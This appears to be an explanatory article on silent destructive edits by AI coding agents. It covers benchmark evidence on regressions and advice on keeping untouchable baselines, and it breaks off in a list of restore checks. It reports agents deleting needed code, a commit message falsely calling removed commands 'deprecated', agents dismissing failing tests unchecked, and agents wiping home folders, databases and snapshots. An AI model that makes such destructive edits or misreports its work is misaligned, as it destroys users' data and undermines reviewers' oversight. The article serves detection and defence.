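# Detecting silent destructive edits by long-running AI coding agents

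## What silent destructive edits are and why ordinary checks miss them

A silent destructive edit is a change to a program that removes or breaks something still needed, where neither the author's report of the change nor the existing checks reveal the damage. Human programmers have always made such edits, but they matter more when made by AI coding agents, which are AI models that use tools to read, edit and run code over many steps with little human input. An agent may keep working for hours or days after such an edit, building each later change on the damaged code.

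### How an agent changes code

*How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks the result and repeats these steps until it finishes the task. To fix a failing test, for example, it runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. A test is a short piece of code that calls part of the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. Programmers keep a collection of tests, called a test suite, largely to catch regressions.

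The agent can edit a file in two ways. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the Edit tool replaces one exact string with another, and normally works only if the old string occurs exactly once in the file. The Write tool creates a file or overwrites an existing one. Edit leaves everything outside the replaced string unchanged. When the agent overwrites a file with Write, the model has to generate every line of the new version, so any line it fails to reproduce is lost, even though the agent never chose to delete anything.

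How often models lose content this way depends heavily on the kind of document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) put 19 models through chains of 20 edits in which every second edit should have reversed the one before, so a perfect model would end with the original text. Across 52 kinds of document, the three strongest models corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping it intact. Tools for editing files and running code did not help the four models tested with them, partly because those models still tended to write out files. Any one edit is therefore fairly unlikely to drop a line of Python, which is one reason people do not look for missing lines.

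Most projects keep their files under version control, which Git's *About Version Control* defines as a system that records changes to files over time so that people can recall specific versions later. Most programmers use Git. A repository stores the files and their history. GNU's *VCS Concepts* explains that committing records a set of changes in the repository, together with a descriptive entry. A diff lists the lines added and removed between two versions. Uncommitted work has no recorded history to compare it with.

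An agent usually commits its changes to a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version alone. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes this as a place for collaborators to discuss and review the work before it is merged. The reviewer sees a diff and a description, usually written by the agent. Meanwhile, an automatic service called continuous integration (CI) builds the proposed version and runs the test suite on it. If the tests pass and the reviewer approves, somebody merges the branch, and the change becomes part of the code that everyone else starts from.

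### Four kinds of damage

The simplest silent destructive edit deletes needed code. In *Agent deletes existing code while making small edits*, a report on a Google developer forum, a user describes asking for a few added lines and getting a diff that removes large unrelated blocks. A better documented case is *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, a bug report on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In June 2026, an agent that should have added some shortcuts to a Makefile, a file of named shortcuts for longer commands, replaced the file's roughly 110 lines with 31, deleting the working commands for testing, building and deploying. When other code depends on the deleted part, the program fails to build or start, which exposes the loss. The deletion is easier to miss if only people use that part, as here, or if the program needs it only under unusual conditions.

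Behaviour can also change while the code still runs. Schneier on Security's *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (2025) describes an outage that began when a model, while moving code between files, changed a "break", which exits a loop, to a "continue", which starts the loop's next iteration. The change turned an error-logging step into an infinite loop that crashed the system. Nothing was missing from the moved code, and the fault could appear only when an error occurred. Security weaknesses may stay hidden much longer because the program still does everything its users ask. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 cases in which agents' code passed the study's first levels of verification but failed the task's security purpose. In 52 of them, the agent had introduced a vulnerability that was not in the original code.

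Merging can cause problems that neither branch contains alone. If two workers have changed the same lines, Git stops and somebody must choose between the versions. An agent that keeps only its own version discards the other worker's change, and the resulting file looks normal. The two changes can also contradict each other when they touch different lines. Suppose one branch makes a function return prices in cents instead of euros, and another adds a page that still expects euros. Each branch passes its own tests, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. This is a semantic conflict, and it shows up only if somebody tests the merged version on a case that involves both changes.

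Finally, an agent can destroy tests, data or uncommitted files. A deleted test cannot fail, so the suite still passes, and the only trace in the test run is a lower test count. Lost data and uncommitted files leave no trace in a pull request, though their owner may well notice the loss. *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, for example, is a user's report that OpenAI's coding agent replaced a local folder with an outdated copy and that Git's recovery commands found nothing useful. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic warns that these copies cannot undo actions on databases or other remote systems.

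### Mistakes and requested deletions

Developers often ask an agent to retire an old feature, and the diff of a requested deletion can be identical to that of a mistake. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know what the user asked for and whether anyone still relies on the code. The agent's own description is not reliable evidence of either. In the Makefile case, the agent called the lost commands "deprecated" in its commit message, although the user had not asked for their removal and they were still in use.

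A rule against deletions would not solve the problem, because agents also err by deleting too little. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) took 34 repair tasks in which the human fix had removed a particular piece of code, and added a check that the code was gone. Of 86 attempts by four models that passed the original tests, 29 left the code in place, though some of those may be valid repairs by another route. On a separate set of tasks that consisted purely of deletion, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5% of the time even when the prompt specified the exact lines to remove, mostly because it also deleted other lines or added code of its own. Agents also delete less than people in ordinary work. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that the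 agents' requests removed fewer lines.

### The discount example

Suppose that an online shop keeps the rules for its discount codes in one file of about 150 lines, which includes the following:

```python
@dataclass
class DiscountCode:
    rate: float
    expires: date

def apply_discount(price, code, today):
    if today > code.expires: return price
    return price * (1 - code.rate)
```

A code with a rate of 0.2 that expires on 30 June brings a price of 100 down to 80 on 1 June. On 1 July the function returns the full 100. A developer now asks an agent to add a currency field to the discount codes. One inserted line would do. The agent writes out the whole file again instead, with new comments and the functions in a different order, and these parts come out as follows:

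```python
@dataclass
class DiscountCode:
    rate: float
    expires: date
    currency: str = "EUR"

def apply_discount(price, code, today):
    return price * (1 - code.rate)
```

The edit adds the new field but also removes the expiry check, so on 1 July the shop accepts an expired code and charges 80. Every test uses a valid code, so none of them fail, and the agent reports that it has added the field and that all tests pass.

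Nothing in that report is false. The agent accidentally dropped the line while copying, so a summary of what it set out to do would not mention the loss. To expose it, the summary would have to start from the diff and explain each removed line. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a clear mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. Among 432 descriptions that human annotators judged at least partly inconsistent, 22% left out significant changes. Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' descriptions resemble their diffs slightly more closely than people's do. But the first study scored descriptions on such things as their length relative to the change and the file types they mention, and the second on overall text similarity, so one unmentioned line in a long diff would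 hardly change either score.

The tests miss the edit simply because none of them covers a date after 30 June. A test that calls the function with the date 1 July and expects 100 would catch it, but somebody would have to write that test before the edit, and the agent would have to leave it unchanged. CI doesn't help because it runs the same tests on another machine. A linter, which scans code for suspicious patterns, might flag the edit because the function still takes `today` as an input but no longer uses it.

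The diff is the first check that contains evidence of the deletion. If the agent had only added one line and removed one, the diff would have been two lines long and most readers would have noticed the removal. After the rewrite, the diff has well over a hundred lines added and well over a hundred removed, and the missing check is listed among removed lines that reappear elsewhere in the file. flyingpenguin's *Let AI Dangle* quotes an account by the engineers behind the "break" and "continue" outage, who missed their fault for the same reason, "in a sea of green and red". They complained that Git recognises a file that has been moved and altered, but not a block moved and altered within a file. A diff would help catch the discount edit only if it were small, or if somebody filtered out the moved lines and listed only those that had vanished.

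Coding models often make large changes for small tasks. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small faults in 400 short Python programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair in advance. In one case, changing a single line was enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both versions passed the same five tests. Instructing models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, where zero means no more change than the repair needed. The instruction is easy to add, but it leaves about two thirds of the excess in place.

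The reviewer comes last and has the hardest job. They must find the missing line and also know that a customer with an expired code should pay full price, which neither the description nor any test mentions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. One read and approved every line. Others treated passing tests as proof of correct code, or skimmed the agent's summary and the diff for anything odd. Some also pointed out that every round of corrections requires a complete new review, because the agent may have changed something elsewhere. A reviewer who skims would approve the discount edit because the tests pass and the summary is accurate. In the Makefile case, the deletion was in a commit of about 62 files, most of them unrelated to it.

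### Miss rate and false alarm rate

A check's miss rate is the share of faulty changes it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound changes it rejects. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and a check accepts 4 of those 10 and rejects 9 of the 90 sound ones, its miss rate is 40% and its false alarm rate is 10%. Both rates are necessary because a check that rejects every change has a miss rate of zero but is useless for deciding which changes to accept.

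A check's miss rate, the share of faulty changes it accepts, is easy to confuse with the share of accepted changes that are faulty. The check above misses two in every five faults, but only 4 of the 85 changes it accepts, under 5%, are faulty. A team that looked only at accepted changes would overrate the check. Published figures can be confused in the same way. When Gong and colleagues tested their automatic score on 600 hand-labelled pull requests, it found 54.8% of the misleading descriptions, so its miss rate was about 45%. About a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were not misleading, but that is different from the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound descriptions that were flagged.

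A miss rate also depends on the mix of faults used to measure it. The shop's test suite might catch nine in ten regressions across the whole program, but it would still miss every edit that removes the expiry check.

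## How often agents break working code and how the damage accumulates

The discount edit is an invented example, so it cannot show how common such edits are. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They give agents a long series of tasks in real software projects and check the results with tests the agents cannot see. In most of the benchmarks below, every task after the first starts from whatever code the agent left, and nobody tells the agent whether that code works.

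### How often a working test starts to fail

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) give the most direct recent figures in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent worked through a whole chain but began every request in a fresh conversation, so it knew its earlier work only from reading the code. After each request, the researchers ran the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. Ten models made eight attempts at each chain. A previously passing test began to fail in 22.9% of attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on this measure, and in 42.8% of attempts by Kimi K3, the worst. The broken test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. Cuadron and Gupta also had a model sort the failed requests by cause, though no person checked its labels. For all but one of the agents,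 the most common cause was damage to behaviour unrelated to the request.

Earlier in the year, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported far higher rates. Each of its 100 tasks begins with an old version of a Python project, and the goal is to reach the version its developers had an average of 233 days later. In each of up to 20 rounds, a planning agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a programming agent changes the code to meet them. The researchers tested 20 models from eight companies. Most avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, did so in more than half. But the programming agent was not allowed to run tests, as coding agents normally do after an edit, so the figures show how often models cause regressions when they cannot test their own changes.

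Chen and colleagues also found that regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, and that for 11 of the 20 each regression affected a smaller share of the tests as the task went on. They suggest that models meet the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, which produces many small, local changes. That is plausible, but the evidence for the pattern is thin. If each model's trend were equally likely to go up or down, 12 or more of the 20 would go up about a quarter of the time. If the pattern is real, it makes detection harder, because people are more likely to dismiss one failing test among hundreds as a glitch, and tests are more likely to completely miss damage to a small part of the program.

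*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. Ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, developed 73 software features in two to ten stages. In 7.3% of the runs where the new behaviour passed its tests at every stage, some of that behaviour no longer worked by the end. In 3.3% of the runs where the finished feature worked, the agent had broken something the project could do before the run.

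The two sets of results are closer than they seem. Wang and colleagues' percentages exclude every run in which the new behaviour had already failed, and their features average 3.6 stages, while Cuadron and Gupta's chains have 20 requests. If every request in those chains carried the same risk, between 1% and 3% of requests would break a working test, which gives a roughly 5% to 10% chance of a break over 3.6 stages. A long series of requests often breaks something that the tests cover, even though a single request seldom does.

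### Failing tests or messy code

An agent's earlier work could hold back its later work in two ways. The code may already fail some tests, so the next task starts from a broken program. Or it may pass every test but be hard to build on, for example because it is repetitive or badly organised. A team needs to know which problem does more harm, because better tests would help with broken programs and cleaning up the code would help with messy ones.

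*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark that separates the effect of inherited code from the difficulty of the task. It contains 100 episodes from 50 Python projects, each made up of three tasks from the project's history in their original order. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, with the same instructions and hidden tests. In one run it starts from code that contains the human developers' solutions to the earlier tasks, and in the other from code that contains its own. Any consistent difference between the runs must come from the inherited code. The researchers also replayed the developers' changes and kept only episodes in which the earlier tests continued to pass, apart from a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If one of the remaining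 tests fails on the agent's code, the cause is something the agent did or left undone.

The experiment produced 1,996 pairs of runs from five coding systems (Mini-SWE-Agent, Agentless, SE-Agent, OpenHands and Claude Code), each tested with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code, and they solved fewer in all ten combinations of system and model. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

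In those figures, a task counts as solved if its own tests pass. When Pan and colleagues also required all tests from earlier tasks to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.6-Luna, kept only 24% of episodes fully correct through all three tasks.

Pan and colleagues then split the pairs according to the state of the agent's code at the start of the task:

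| Agent's code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Success here means that the tests for the new task and all earlier tasks pass. The large gap in the upper row is partly a matter of definition, since an inherited failure counts against the agent until the agent repairs it. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often in these cases. The lower row shows no such disadvantage. After the researchers removed the few tasks that the agent's earlier work had already solved by accident or that they could not check, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agent's own code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points against it to 6.1 points in favour.

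Code that passes all earlier tests tends to come from easier episodes, as the higher success rates in the lower row suggest. But each comparison is between two runs of the same task, so an easy episode is easy whether the agent starts from human or agent-written code. When agent-written code passed all earlier tests, the next agent did as well on it as on human code, which indicates that the harm comes from failures that nobody caught.

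In 28% of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the tests failed because the work was missing. In another 38% the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26% the failures involved missing names or functions that expected different inputs. The two-thirds figure therefore does not measure how many repositories agents damaged. Silent destructive edits account for only some of the failures, and the study does not count them separately. However, an unfinished task can have the same effect on later work as a destructive edit if neither the agent nor anyone else knows about it.

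An agent's mistake in one task can make it fail the next, as happened in python_unidiff, a library for reading diffs. Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to add a function that reads a diff from a string. The agent split the string into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept strings too. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own, it read the faulty function, reused the same method and failed again.

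Pan and colleagues' other case, parse_crontab, is a loss that no earlier test could have revealed. The task was to make a scheduling library run under Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers gave the old name a new meaning for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the function that the task used:

```python
# The developers' change, near the top of the file
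if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
    xrange = range

# The agent's change, inside one function
for tt in range(2, to_test):

# Code that the developers added later
for index in xrange(6):
```

Both changes passed the tests for this task and the next. Then new code from the project's history used `xrange`. When the agent's task was to let a range of weekdays end on Sunday, 8 of the 10 tests failed because `xrange` was undefined. Running every earlier test after every change would not have prevented this. Whether the agent was at fault is debatable, since the developers wrote the new code for a file that contained their own definition of `xrange`. The case is more like a semantic conflict between two branches than a deletion.

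SWE-Maintain used two fairly modest models and short episodes, but Cuadron and Gupta reached a similar conclusion with stronger models and longer chains. They compared the same request on developers' code and on agent code that had passed all its tests. Across eleven models, the agents did 1 point worse on their own code on average. Three models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, did clearly worse, by 3 to 4 points, so messy code may do some harm after all. Undetected failures did much more harm. Requests that followed an undetected failure failed 9 to 19 points more often than the same requests did on the developers' code. The table gives Cuadron and Gupta's results for each model. Its last four columns show the share of requests that succeeded, grouped by how many earlier requests were still failing at that point.

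| Model | Attempts in which a passing test broke | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22.9% | 96.5% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.1% | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 61.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.1% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 81.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 78.3% | 69.1% |
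| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.8% | 93.7% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.5% | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.2% | 92.3% | 87.0% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.4% | 90.7% | 84.2% | 75.9% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.8% | 92.1% | 87.1% | 79.9% | 79.1% |

Success falls from left to right for every model, partly because of the requests themselves, since failures cluster in the difficult stretches of a project's history.

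### Why the damage stays

Agents rarely limit the damage by noticing and repairing their earlier mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains, they eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. Agents miss their mistakes even without the memory loss that comes from starting a fresh conversation for each request. Wang and colleagues' agents kept one conversation open for the whole feature, but after a failed stage, they did not notice the error during the next stage in 94.9% of cases. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of later failed stages. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but only 28.5% of complete features.

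The agents sometimes dismissed failing tests without checking the cause. In Wang and colleagues' runs, 367 stages ended with the agent's own last test failing. In 321 of these, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. The agent had checked this by running the same test on the code it started from in only 23 of the 321 stages. Some of these explanations may have been correct.

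Telling agents that their code has failed helps, but only to a limited extent. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, sent 12 models messages about requirements that their code failed to meet, and only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two rounds of correction. Cuadron and Gupta told their agents only that verification had failed and allowed one attempt at repair. As a result, the share of chains that ended with every test passing rose by 1 to 22 points, depending on the model. The share in which a working test broke also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because a repair can itself damage working code.

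The simplest checks, such as whether the code builds, also miss some of the accumulated damage. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 320 successive requests on 32 web applications, found that runtime errors became more frequent as requests accumulated, while build failures remained generally rare.

### How the code itself decays

Agents' code does get worse over time, even if the effect on the next task is small. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write programs from scratch and then extend them, over 36 problems with 196 steps in total. They scored the code on verbosity and structural erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few tangled functions. To calculate it, they weighted each function by its cyclomatic complexity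 (roughly the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps. Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects' histories, and the agents' code was on average 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the projects' code. When agents were instructed to avoid wasteful code, their programs started out better, but with one exception the programs still got worse over later steps. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier steps, at only 14.8% of the steps.

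SlopCodeBench cannot establish that the decay caused the failures, because it never gives an agent the same step on clean code. Pan and colleagues examined tasks where the agent's code had passed all earlier tests, and found no association between failure on the next task and any of six properties of the agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity. But only 36 tasks failed on the agent's code after succeeding on the developers' code, which is a small sample for detecting a moderate effect, and a three-task episode is too short for a function to grow to 240 lines. Decay may also matter more to people than to agents, because a reviewer will find it harder to spot one missing condition in a function of 240 lines than in one of 38.

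### When the task is to delete

Most of the tasks so far involve adding or changing something. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested deletion. They took code that developers had removed from 34 Python projects, put it back into the current versions, and kept the cases where this made at least one passing test file fail. The agent must find and remove the obsolete code, which averages 257 lines spread over about 16 files, without harming anything else. It solves the task only if every file in a hidden set of tests passes afterwards.

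GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 23.0% of the 200 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 21.5%, GLM-5.3 17.5%, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3 13.5% each, Qwen3.8-27B 9.5% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 1.0%. Agents often left obsolete code in place, and even GPT-6 Astra removed only about three-quarters of the lines it should have. Several agents also frequently ran out of time. The low scores therefore do not mean that most attempts destroyed something.

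All seven models broke working code, in 115 of the 791 runs where the tests could detect it, a regression rate of 14.5%. The full experiment had 1,400 runs, with each model attempting 200 tasks. In 87 of those tasks, the reinserted code had already made every test file fail, so the tests could detect further damage in only the other 113. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers counted whole test files, and the count stays the same if an agent breaks another test in a file that was already failing.

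In 72 of the 115 runs, the agent also made at least one failing test file pass. Suppose 39 test files fail before the cleanup and 12 fail after it. The agent can truthfully report an improvement, but one of the 12 may be a file that used to pass. Finding that file requires comparing the results file by file instead of by total.

The agents' own tests were not a reliable safeguard either. While cleaning up explainshell, a program that explains command lines, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed. It then wrote a test to check that the method was gone, and the test passed. One of the project's own test files called the method and failed. Kimi K3's test could not have exposed the mistake because it was based on the same false assumption as the deletion, that the method was no longer needed.

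RepoClean makes the problem unusually visible because its obsolete code interferes with the program. In an ordinary project, old code mostly doesn't break anything, so an agent has fewer clues about what it may remove. The share of obsolete lines that three of the models removed fell by 28 to 37 percentage points when Yuan and colleagues asked for a general repair of the program instead of a cleanup. Agents both removed too much and left too much in place, as they did in the deletion tasks of Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues.

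### Files that the tests do not cover

Tests rarely check a repository's settings, data and documentation in detail. The best evidence on edits to these files comes from DELEGATE-52, an April 2026 benchmark in which Laban and colleagues had models make edits and then reverse them.

In one such round trip, the model splits an account book into one file for each category of expense and then, in a new session, merges the files back together in date order. For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the contents of the original and the restored version and scores their similarity. In a recipe, writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it a lot. After ten round trips, the average score was 80.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. Across all 19 models, the score fell by about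 half on average.

About 80% of the content loss came from single round trips that lost at least ten points each, with little or no damage in between. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55% of GPT-5.4's had at least one such failure. A reviewer who finds the first few edits clean therefore still knows little about the next ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. Counting the entries in a data file before and after an edit would catch the deletions but miss a changed price.

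The 17 models that kept Python code intact scored at least 98%, but code with that score can still contain a silent destructive edit. The expiry check in the discount example is one line of about 150, less than 1% of the file. The documents were also short, at 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In a separate experiment with various kinds of document, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% after 20 edits on 1,000-token documents but only 59.9% on 10,000-token documents.

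An agent that edits Python safely may be less reliable with a settings file, a price list or a manual in the same repository. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, reached 98% on only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Models did better on highly structured formats, such as database definitions, than on ordinary prose, so documentation is probably at more risk than configuration. But errors in configuration may do more harm. A reader may notice an incorrect sentence in a manual, but if a time limit is changed from 30 seconds to 300, the program will use the new value because it is still a valid setting.

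The strongest models' average loss of about a quarter is a poor estimate of the damage from everyday edits to such files. DELEGATE-52 tests edits that reorganise the whole document, and Laban and colleagues found that splitting, merging and sorting into categories did more damage than local changes. An agent that changes one setting by exact replacement, using a tool such as Claude Code's Edit, leaves the rest of the file unchanged. Newer models probably also lose less. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

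### What the rates cannot show about deployed agents

A company that uses coding agents can't use any of these benchmarks to predict what share of its pull requests will contain a silent destructive edit. The benchmarks run agents without the people and checks that normally surround them, which makes the rates too high. In SWE-Maintain, for example, the agent cannot run the tests of earlier tasks. In a well-run project, those tests would be part of the test suite, and CI would report many of the failures before anyone merged the change.

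Other features of the benchmarks make the rates too low. The benchmarks count a regression only if a test covers the behaviour, so an edit like the one to the discount code would not appear in most of these results. The projects also tend to be small. Half of those in SWE-Maintain have fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and most of the other benchmarks also use public Python projects, although FeatureArc includes three other languages. A company's main product may have hundreds of times as much code, with more connections between its parts than an agent can read through before each edit. These errors may not cancel out the ones that make the rates too high, and nobody has measured either.

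The rates also don't show that agents break working code more often than people do. The studies by Pan and colleagues and by Cuadron and Gupta used only histories in which the developers' own changes passed the tests, so their comparisons include no human failures. The developers had presumably made mistakes before reaching those versions and corrected them with the help of tests, colleagues and user complaints. A fair comparison would give people the same requests with no feedback and run the same hidden tests on the results.

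The counts also do not measure severity. A test that fails because an error message's wording changed counts as much as one that fails because customers can no longer pay. Comparisons within a benchmark carry over to real projects more easily than the rates do, because both sides worked under the same artificial conditions. In both SWE-Maintain and Cuadron and Gupta's chains, agents did about as well on tested agent code as on human code, and clearly worse on code with unreported failures. Even a team that does not know its own rate of damage therefore has reason to check each change before the next one builds on it.

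## Recording a baseline and listing what each change removes

A baseline is a reliable record of the code, tests and behaviour at an earlier point. Without one, nobody can tell what a change removed. To make a baseline, a team copies the whole project, stores the copy where the agent cannot alter it, tests that it can be restored, and lists what it contains. After each change, the team lists the project's contents again and checks for missing entries.

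### Copying the project

Git divides the files in a project folder into three groups. It records changes to tracked files. It does not record untracked files, such as a script that somebody wrote this morning and has not yet added. Ignored files match patterns in a file called `.gitignore`, which keeps them out of the repository on purpose. Each group has its own listing command:

```bash
git ls-files                                         # tracked
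git ls-files --others --exclude-standard             # untracked
git ls-files --others --ignored --exclude-standard   # ignored
```

Commits contain only tracked files, so a copy downloaded from the repository lacks the other two groups, along with any uncommitted changes. Many ignored files, such as downloaded libraries, are easy to replace, but others, such as local settings, passwords or a small test database, may exist nowhere else. The safest snapshot is a copy of the entire folder, including the hidden `.git` folder where Git keeps the history. If the libraries are too large to copy, the team should write down which folders it left out and check that the project builds without them. The snapshot will probably contain passwords, so it needs the same protection as they do.

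A program's main database is usually stored outside the project folder, so it needs a separate export. The team should copy the folder and export the database before the agent starts and again after each accepted change. It should keep the older copies, because a mistake that nobody notices will be in every later one.

### Why local history is not enough

The `.git` folder normally sits inside the project, so an agent that can delete the project's files can usually delete their history as well. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes a case from September 2026 in which a developer on Windows asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a project. The existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, Windows links that look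 like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted files in the live project, though it left the junctions themselves in place.

The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 were part of the old mirror. The developer believes the other 48,218 were live. The deletion took 103 seconds and included the `.git` folder. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the history was unrecoverable, and the developer had no current copy in a remote repository. All of this comes from the developer's Reddit post, which was no longer online when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

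As soon as the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, so this was not a silent destructive edit. But a prompt and honest warning is of little use to someone with nothing to restore from. Although the mirror may have looked like a backup, there was only one copy of the files wherever it contained a junction to the live project.

An agent can also delete far more than one project. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files while running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most of these cases involved `$HOME`, a setting that gives programs the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder, then deleted the real personal folder by mistake. This can happen if the new value applies to only one command and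 the clean-up command after it still uses the old value. The users had typically given Codex full access and switched off its sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach. A personal folder often holds all of its owner's projects, so deleting it also deletes their Git histories and any backups stored beside them.

The agent should not make its own baseline, because even work meant to protect data can destroy it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook a personal folder for a temporary copy and deleted it. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that another developer lost 700 GB while testing safeguards against deletion.

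Smaller accidents can destroy work while leaving the history intact. The command `git reset --hard` returns tracked files to a recorded version, discarding any uncommitted changes to them, and `git clean` deletes untracked files. In *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, yurukusa counted three unrelated reports between 25 April and 8 May 2026 of Claude Code destroying uncommitted work with Git commands. Only a snapshot of the folder itself would have contained this work, because a remote copy of the repository includes only committed changes.

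### Keeping the copy out of reach

The agent must not have permission to change or delete the snapshot. The simplest arrangement is a backup program on another machine that reads the project folder at set times, using an account whose password the agent does not have. If the agent's machine sends the copies instead, it needs permission to write to the store, so the store should accept new snapshots but prevent old ones from being overwritten or deleted. A service that continuously mirrors the folder cannot replace these snapshots, because it also copies deletions.

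Snapshots also need different credentials from the data they protect. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, 2026) links to a report that two and a half years of records were lost. Many hosting services let one administrator account delete both a database and its snapshots, so an agent with that account can remove both in one operation.

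The repository's history needs a remote copy with similar limits. The agent needs permission only to push new commits to its own branch. The server should refuse forced pushes, which replace existing history, and should not let the agent delete branches.

A sandbox makes accidents less likely, but it is not always available. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. A sandbox also has to let the agent write to the project folder, where silent destructive edits happen.

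### Testing a restore

A team doesn't know whether a backup is usable until it has restored it. It should test the restore in an empty folder on a machine that cannot reach the original files. A snapshot full of junctions would seem complete on the original machine because every link would still lead to a real file, but the links would be broken on a machine without access to those files.

Four checks are enough for most projects:

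1. Calculate a hash of every restored file, which is a short code that changes if the contents change, and compare it with the hash recorded when the snapshot was taken.
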